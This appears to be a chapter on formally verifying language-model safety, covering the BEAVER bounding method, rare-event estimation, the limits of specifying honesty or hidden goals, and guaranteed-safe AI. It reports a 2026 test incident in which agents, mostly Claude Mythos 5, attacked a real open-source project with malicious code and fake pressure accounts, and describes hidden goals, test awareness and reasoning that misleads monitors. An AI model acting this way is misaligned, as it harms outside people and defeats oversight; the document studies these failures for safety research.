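No verifier described so far can give useful bounds for a large language model over a whole set of input texts at once. A verifier can avoid this problem by fixing one prompt and running the model exactly. The abstraction then applies to the model's answers, because the verifier explores only some of them and allows for any content in the rest. This approach has worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

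### Counting unexplored answers both ways

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and this tree is far too large to search completely. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences.

Suppose a verifier has found safe answers with a total probability of 0.6 and harmful ones with a total of 0.1. The remaining 0.3 belongs to branches it has not explored. The probability that the model answers safely is therefore at least 0.6, if all of these branches lead to harmful answers, and at most 0.9, if they all lead to safe ones.

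### How BEAVER explores the tree

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a verifier of the same name that computes both bounds. It needs a checker, which is a program that labels any complete answer as safe or harmful. BEAVER stores the explored part of the tree as a token trie, with one token on each edge. The ends of the trie make up the frontier, and each end is a safe answer, a harmful answer or still open. BEAVER works as follows:

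1. It starts with the empty answer, which is open and has probability 1. The bounds on the probability of a safe answer are 0 and 1.
2. It picks the open end with the highest probability.
3. If this is a finished answer, BEAVER runs the checker and records the label. If it is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once and replaces it with a new open end for each possible next token.
4. The lower bound is the total probability of the safe answers, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total for the harmful ones. BEAVER returns to step 2 until no open end has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until it has used up its budget of model runs.

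In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model has to write a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The checker rejects any answer containing "rm", which deletes files, or either of two other risky strings. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER checks four complete answers.

| Answer checked | Safe so far | Harmful so far | Open | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
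| ls -la | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 1 |
| ls | 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 to 1 |
| echo ~ | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 to 1 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.58 to 0.91 |

As with branch-and-bound, BEAVER can stop at any time and still have sound bounds, because every possible answer either has been checked or belongs to exactly one open end. Expanding an open end divides its probability among the new ends, so neither bound changes. Checking an answer removes its probability from the open total, which either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper bound.

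BEAVER expands the most likely unfinished answer first. This reaches any given tolerance in the fewest model runs, because every method has to expand all the unfinished answers whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands no others. But it isn't the best rule for every purpose. In one test on insecure code, a rule that favoured branches near known violations certified 73 prompts as safe instead of 54, with 30% more model runs.

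BEAVER also uses two shortcuts. Modern models have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens, so at each step BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely tokens and counts the rest as open. It also counts a whole branch as harmful as soon as no continuation could make the partial answer safe again. In the example, rejecting every answer that begins with "rm" or "chmod" lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

### How often BEAVER certified prompts as safe

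Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the model's answer passes the checker with probability at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. BEAVER certifies a prompt as safe once its lower bound on this probability reaches 0.9, and as risky once its upper bound falls below 0.9. A safe prompt can therefore produce a harmful answer up to one time in ten.

They tested five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks:

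- Privacy: the prompt asks for a person's email address, and the checker looks for any of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.
- Insecure code: the model continues a C or C++ program just before a line known to be insecure, and the checker searches for patterns of known weaknesses.
- Toxicity: the model completes a sentence, and the checker is a classifier that scores the text for toxicity.

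Each task had 300 prompts, all with added instructions that pressure the model to misbehave, so the results do not describe ordinary use. The table shows total results for the five models.

| Task | Longest answer | Certified risky | Certified safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 of 1,500 | 641 | 91 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 of 1,500 | 214 | 694 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 of 1,500 | 218 | 313 |

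BEAVER certified 43% of the privacy cases as safe, but only about 14% of the cases on each of the other tasks. On toxicity, 216 of the 218 safe results came from the two Qwen3 models. BEAVER certified almost none of the prompts for the other three models as safe. Few of those prompts stayed undecided, so the main reason was that the models did produce toxic text. On insecure code, almost half of the cases stayed undecided.

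The comparison method samples complete answers at random and adds up the exact probability of each distinct answer. Its bounds are also sound, but every sample requires generating a whole answer, and a repeated answer adds no information. On privacy, it used 13 times as many model runs as BEAVER to reach similar conclusions. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the runs. Part of that gain probably comes from BEAVER rejecting whole branches at the first toxic phrase, while the sampling method counts only one complete answer at a time.

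### Longer answers leave wider gaps

On privacy, the average gap between the bounds was at most 0.043 for every model. On toxicity, it ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4, even though the tolerance was ten times stricter. These tasks differ in more than length, because an email address can vary less than a sentence, and Wadhwa and colleagues did not test length separately. But length matters because each added token lowers an answer's probability. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, the most likely answer has a probability of 0.19 at 16 tokens, 0.034 at 32 and less than 0.001 at 66. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would then never check an answer of 66 tokens or more, so if all the answers were that long, the lower bound would stay at 0.

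Certifying a prompt as safe is harder than certifying it as risky, because BEAVER can reject a branch after a few words but has to follow a safe answer to its end. Refusals are hard to certify because a model can phrase them in many ways, each with a low probability. In a separate test on toxicity, 301 of the chains of reasoning sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse, and BEAVER could certify the answer as safe for only one of them.

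More computation increases the number of prompts certified safe, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised that number from 24 to 93 out of 300, but the average number of model runs rose from 219 to 6,126. Changing how the model samples tokens has a larger effect. Wadhwa and colleagues verified the model's full distribution, while many developers use settings that favour likely tokens and exclude unlikely ones. With one such setting, the number of undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9 and the number certified safe rose from 53 to 189. These certificates apply only if the deployed model uses the same setting.

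### From single prompts to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from thousands of combinations of a request and a set of adversarial instructions, so they could use standard statistics to estimate the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for each of the five models. For insecure code, the lower bound is at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxicity, the lower bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

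These are lower limits on the true share of risky prompts because undecided prompts count as not risky. An upper limit would have to use the number certified as safe. For Llama-3.3-70B on toxicity, one prompt in 300 was certified as safe, so nearly all the prompts could be risky.

The same combination works for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers sample the reasoning, and BEAVER bounds the answer that follows. On insecure code, the reasoning of two models often contained a draft that passed the checker. BEAVER certified the final answer as risky after 22% of these drafts for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, which weakens the evidence of a mismatch between the draft and the final answer.

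### Bounds in one direction

Some methods bound the probability from one side only. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a lower bound on the probability of harm. To find harmful answers quickly, the search favours branches where the model's activations resemble those for known harmful answers. If this resemblance is misleading, the bound is looser but still sound.

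One experiment prompted Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and used a checker that looked for three chemical names. With about 1,000 generated tokens, the search proved that the probability of harm was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, while ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers. A lower bound like this can prove that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and gave it a budget similar to BEAVER's, it certified 20 of 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B as risky, while BEAVER certified 47.

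A lower bound is enough to show that a model leaks something. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) lower-bounds the probability that a model reproduces a training text almost word for word. The search keeps about 20 of the most likely partial answers at each step. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gives the exact text with probability 0.143, and adding two close variants raises the total to 0.358.

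An upper bound on harm is more useful for safety. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) obtain one that holds for every prompt by changing the system. They train a small guide model only on text about the permitted topic. The system returns the main model's answer only if the main model's probability for that answer is at most c times the guide's. If the system makes up to T attempts, the probability that it returns any particular answer is at most T × c × the guide's probability for that answer. The guide doesn't read the prompt, so no prompt can raise this limit.

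However, the limit applies to one answer at a time. If it is 10⁻¹² for each harmful answer and there are 10¹² of them, the combined limit is 1, which is useless. Emde and colleagues note that adding up the limits for all forbidden answers is also intractable, so they check a finite sample.

### Bounds, confidence intervals and estimates

Suppose we sample 1,000 answers to a prompt and none is harmful. The estimated probability of harm is 0, which could easily be wrong. The standard 95% confidence interval (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) runs from 0 to 0.37%. Intervals computed this way contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments, but we can't tell whether this experiment is an exception. BEAVER's bounds involve no sampling, so they have no such exceptions.

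To get this certainty, BEAVER used an average of 538 model runs per toxicity prompt, which is enough to sample about 17 answers of 32 tokens instead. If none of the 17 were harmful, the confidence interval would run from zero to about 20%, which is similar to or narrower than BEAVER's average gap. More samples narrow the interval quickly, even for long answers. With 1,000 harmless samples, the upper limit is only 1.4% even at a confidence level of 99.9999%. Sampling is therefore often more informative for a developer who wants to show that harm is uncommon. A deterministic bound is more useful when someone could repeat an experiment until it gives a favourable result, or when a search can find harmful answers that sampling would miss.

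Neither approach easily rules out very rare harm. A system that answers ten requests per second handles about 315 million a year, so one harmful answer a year corresponds to a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per answer. BEAVER could prove a rate this low only if the open probability were also below that level, but for toxicity the discarded tokens and branches alone accounted for 1.8% on average.

Researchers therefore estimate such probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They draw answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference. If a harmful answer has probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one, each occurrence counts as 0.001. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer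 samples. Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, 95% of their estimates were typically within a factor of about 16.

These estimates can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some of the harmful answers. Suppose a second harmful answer also has probability 0.0001 in the original model but only 10⁻⁹ in the altered one. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, so the estimate will be half the true value. If the answer does appear, it is weighted by 100,000, and the estimate rises to about 100, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but this is little help to someone who runs it once.

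Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of the altered one. They generate more continuations of partial answers that seem likely to become harmful, and weight the samples so that the estimate is correct on average. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study the related problem of estimating how often random inputs trigger a given output. They report that some methods often return 0 for the rarest events, while another tends to overestimate their probability.

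### One prompt, one checker and one set of probabilities

BEAVER's bounds for one prompt do not apply to a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover any harm that the checker misses. Writing a checker for leaked email addresses is easy, but few properties that matter for alignment are as easy to check. BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the length limit as complete, so if a model begins with 32 harmless tokens and then writes something toxic, the answer counts as safe.

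Finally, BEAVER uses the next-token probabilities that the software computes, so only people with access to these probabilities can apply it. These values can vary between runs, partly because of floating-point rounding. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a verification of Qwen3-4B, the result changed for three to six of the 300 prompts in a task. A certificate that holds for one run may therefore be false for the next if a bound is very close to 0.9.

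## Which alignment properties could be stated and proved

The proofs described so far concern conditions such as "the class stays the same" or "the answer contains no address from this list". Alignment, meaning that a model reliably acts as its developers intend, involves properties such as honesty and the absence of hidden goals. Someone has to write such a property as a specification before anyone can prove it.

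### What a certificate needs

A certificate for a model that only answers questions needs a set of inputs and a precise condition on the outputs. A certificate for an agent, which acts over many steps by running commands or using websites, also needs a model of the agent's environment, because each action affects what the agent reads next.

A controller might fill a water tank by opening a valve whenever the level is below 8 metres and shutting it otherwise. An open valve raises the level by at most 1 metre per step. If the level starts at 9 metres or less, it never exceeds 9, because one step from below 8 can't take it past 9, and from 8 upwards the valve is shut, so the level can't rise.

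This proof holds however much water people draw. Its environment model is an over-approximation, and the proof applies to the real tank if the model includes everything the tank can do. If rain can also enter, the model omits a real behaviour, and the level could pass 9 even though the proof is mathematically correct.

### From refusals to hidden goals

The table lists five properties, roughly from the easiest to certify to the hardest.

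| Property | Set of inputs | Condition | Main missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses every listed paraphrase of a request | A finite list | The answer is a refusal | A reliable test for refusals |
| No short addition to a prompt triggers a known bad behaviour | Finite but very large | The behaviour does not occur | Bounds tight enough to cover the set |
| An internal feature stays active | A box of activations | An inequality | A proven link to texts and to meaning |
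| The model is honest | A chosen set of questions | Unknown | A definition of what the model believes |
| The model has no hidden goal | Every situation where the goal could matter | Unknown | All three parts |

For refusals, the developer can often run the model on every listed version of the request. If the model always picks its most likely token, each version has one answer, and the remaining difficulty is deciding whether that answer is a refusal. Requiring the answer to begin with "I can't help" is precise, but a model could write those words and then give the instructions anyway.

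Triggers quickly become too numerous to test as they get longer. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token additions to a prompt, which would take 42 minutes to check at a million runs per second, and 127 trillion three-token additions, which would take four years. The condition is also precise only for a behaviour that someone has thought of. Requiring that no addition ever change the answer would be too strict, because adding "in French" should change it.

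A feature's stability is easy to state as a property, but the feature's label comes from a summary of the inputs that activate it. A proof that a "pathogen" feature stays active therefore doesn't establish that the model is processing information about pathogens. Features are also often unstable. Ladner and Althoff compared GPT-2's 20 strongest features before and after paraphrase attacks. In the worst layer, about eight or nine features stayed in the top 20 when the attack could replace one word with a synonym, and about two stayed when another model could rephrase the sentence.

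An honest statement matches what the speaker believes, so a specification of honesty would need a formula that computes a model's beliefs from its weights and activations. No accepted formula exists. The specification can't use truth in place of belief, because a model that repeats a mistake from its training data may be wrong without being dishonest. A proof that a model answers a set of arithmetic questions correctly would establish its accuracy on those questions but not its honesty.

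For hidden goals, we lack even a definition of the set of inputs that a proof should cover. Suppose one model behaves well on every input in a set S but pursues another goal when it reads convincing evidence that nobody is watching, and no input in S contains such evidence. A second model gives the same outputs on S and behaves well on all other inputs. Any specification about outputs on S holds for both models or for neither, so proving it can't rule out the hidden goal. A condition on the activations could distinguish the models, but stating it would require a formula for what counts as a goal.

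### When the condition is a learned classifier

Developers often replace a missing definition with a learned classifier. This can be a network that scores answers for toxicity, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The requirement that the score stay below a threshold is precise enough for a verifier. But the proof establishes only that the score stays below the threshold on the chosen inputs, and the answers may still be harmful.

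The probability of a harmful answer is at most the probability that the classifier flags the answer plus the probability that the answer is harmful and the classifier misses it. Suppose a verifier proves that the classifier flags an answer with probability at most 0.001, but the probability that an answer is harmful and missed is 0.05. The probability of a harmful answer is then at least 0.05, fifty times the proven bound. Bounding the misses would require a definition of harm that doesn't depend on the classifier, which the developer doesn't have.

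People can estimate how often the classifier is wrong by labeling a sample of answers. This estimate applies only to the model and prompts that produced the sample. If the developer then trains the model to get better scores from the classifier, the model may learn to give harmful answers that the classifier misses.

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this limit for BEAVER, whose checker can be a learned classifier or even another language model acting as a judge.

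### Why proofs around known inputs do not cover all prompts

Even with the right condition, local proofs leave most prompts uncovered. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 GPT-2 tokens. If a developer certified a million prompts, and each proof covered 10²⁰ rewordings, the proofs would cover at most 10²⁶ prompts. Most of the remaining prompts are meaningless, but attackers can use meaningless text as well as ordinary requests the developer didn't anticipate.

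Certifying a random sample of prompts supports claims only about the distribution they came from, and attackers don't draw their prompts from that distribution. Even without an attacker, an agent can encounter unfamiliar inputs, because what it reads depends on the websites it visits and its earlier actions.

### The July 2026 cybersecurity incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it asked agents to solve a security challenge on simulated computer networks. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43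 runs with this model were affected.

In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge seem impossible by the intended route.

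A certificate about the model's weights could have ruled this out only if it covered everything the agent might read during a run, including any page on the internet. The condition "never attack a real person" doesn't work if attacks on simulated people are allowed, because a real and a simulated maintainer could produce exactly the same text, and the agent then couldn't treat them differently. A stricter condition, such as "never send anything to an address outside this list", avoids this problem.

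A certificate about the model's answers would not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

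Mythos 5 could therefore satisfy a specification about its answers on inputs where it violates one about its actions. Its beliefs are also harder to define, because its answers and actions suggest different ones.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could also have missed the attack. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but the reasons it gave did not support this. One reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, such reasoning would probably have kept the company's monitor from flagging the behaviour.

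The most practical certificate would have been a proof that the network filter forwards data only to the simulated network and a local copy of the tools the agent needs. Such a proof treats the agent as a program that might send anything, which is the coarsest possible abstraction, so it covers every output the model could produce and nobody has to analyse the weights. If the real filter matched the one in the proof, the agent could not have submitted the code.

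AISI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose rules allowed internet access. No agent tried to break out, so a proof that the sandbox enforced its rules would have remained true throughout the incident. The proof would have helped only if the rules had been the right ones. AISI is now adding finer network controls, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

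A list of approved addresses is less suitable for agents in ordinary use. An agent that helps programmers may have to submit code to real projects, and the list can't separate useful contributions from malicious ones, so someone has to define malicious code.

Better test results can't replace a guarantee either. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also recognised much more often that they might be in an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

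### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply formal guarantees to much more of what powerful AI systems do. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a proof or other checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model

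They point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. They argue that developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, explain why the proofs could come from an AI that nobody trusts. No system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. People could therefore require an AI they don't understand to prove that each action is safe before taking it, and use a simple program to check the proof. If the world model and specification were right, even a system with a hidden goal could take only safe actions, and nobody would have to find that goal in its weights.

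Formal verification has already worked on some demanding systems. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In that programme, components such as seL4, a formally verified operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

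### Models of the physical world

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof is about a mathematical model, while the most feared threats from AI involve physical systems that are too complicated to model and measure accurately. For example, whether a new molecule is dangerous depends on human biology. A world model that leaves out a real biological effect is unsound. A model that allows every effect scientists haven't ruled out may be sound, but under that model almost any new molecule could be deadly, so the system can't prove that a useful one is safe. Similarly, with persuasion, if the model allows a reader to do anything after reading a message, the system can't prove that any message is safe.

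The physical theory behind a proof may also change. *On Controllability of AI*, a 2020 survey, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's doubt that a proof based on current physics would still be relevant after the next revision. A new theory still has to agree with existing measurements, so this matters less for ordinary machines than for an advanced AI that might create conditions nobody has tested.

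Supporters can reply that the world model doesn't have to be exact. Ammann's plan includes models that represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and specifications that limit how much an action raises the risk of harm compared with doing nothing. While the system runs, a monitor would check whether observations still fit the model, and a backup controller could take over if they didn't. In the tank example, a rising water level while the valve is shut would reveal the rain. Monitoring works only if the error becomes visible before it causes serious damage, so it offers little protection against a single irreversible action such as releasing a pathogen.

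The argument for guarantees is therefore much stronger for software and well-understood machines than for biology or human behaviour. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has also moved towards software, though for other reasons. Its original 2024 plan was to demonstrate guarantees in business and safety-critical settings, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

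In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained that the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose because Dalrymple, its director at the time, expected general frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications. The programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its current page.

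Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA attributes these changes to rapid AI progress, so they are not evidence that the mathematics failed. But the programme's current projects will not test whether a gatekeeper could make a powerful general-purpose AI safe.

### What undecidability rules out

A more general objection is that computer science makes such proofs impossible. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The 2020 survey also quotes a researcher's intuition that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible.

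Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking the behavior of a fixed network with bounded input. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible inputs, and each run takes a limited number of steps. In principle, a program could check them all, so the obstacle is the amount of computation. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving a property of one particular program, or designing a program so that the proof is easy.

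Undecidability can return if an agent has unlimited time and external memory, because it could then carry out any computation. Limiting both removes this problem. The condition being checked can also be undecidable. If the model's answer is a program, no algorithm can always decide whether that program is secure, as Wadhwa and colleagues note. For example, a short program could search for a counterexample to a conjecture and stop if it finds one, so proving that it never stops would prove the conjecture. A developer can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that come with a valid proof of security, but this means rejecting some secure programs.

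### Verifying code and plans instead of weights

Checking each program that a model writes is often much easier than verifying the model. Suppose a model writes a program to sort a list. The specification should require that the output is in increasing order and contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. Any program proved to meet both conditions returns the right list, whatever the model's goals are. The specification must also forbid side effects, since the program could otherwise sort the list correctly and then send a copy to someone else.

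The same approach can apply to plans and control systems. For the water tank, the statement "the level is at most 9" is a certificate, because a checker only has to confirm that a single step can't make it false. Finding such a statement for a power grid may be very hard, but an AI could do the search. Ammann proposes using neural networks as certificates. The checker would still have to prove that such a certificate is valid in every state the model allows, so the difficulties of verifying neural networks would remain, on a smaller scale.

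AI-written formal proofs make this approach more practical. Until recently, the effort of proving software correct grew quickly with the software's size, so developers reserved formal proofs for small, critical components. Now AI systems can write some of the proofs, as in Murray's work on rounding errors. ARIA expects proof checking to give AI systems training feedback that is harder to game than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

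The need is also growing because AI can produce code faster than people can review it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide the specification, however. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and proposes tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. An AI can draft a specification, but if the same model also writes the program and the proof, it may overlook the same case in all three or deliberately leave it out, and the proof checker would not detect the omission. People still have to examine the specification, for instance by looking for bad programs that satisfy it, such as the one that always returns an empty list.
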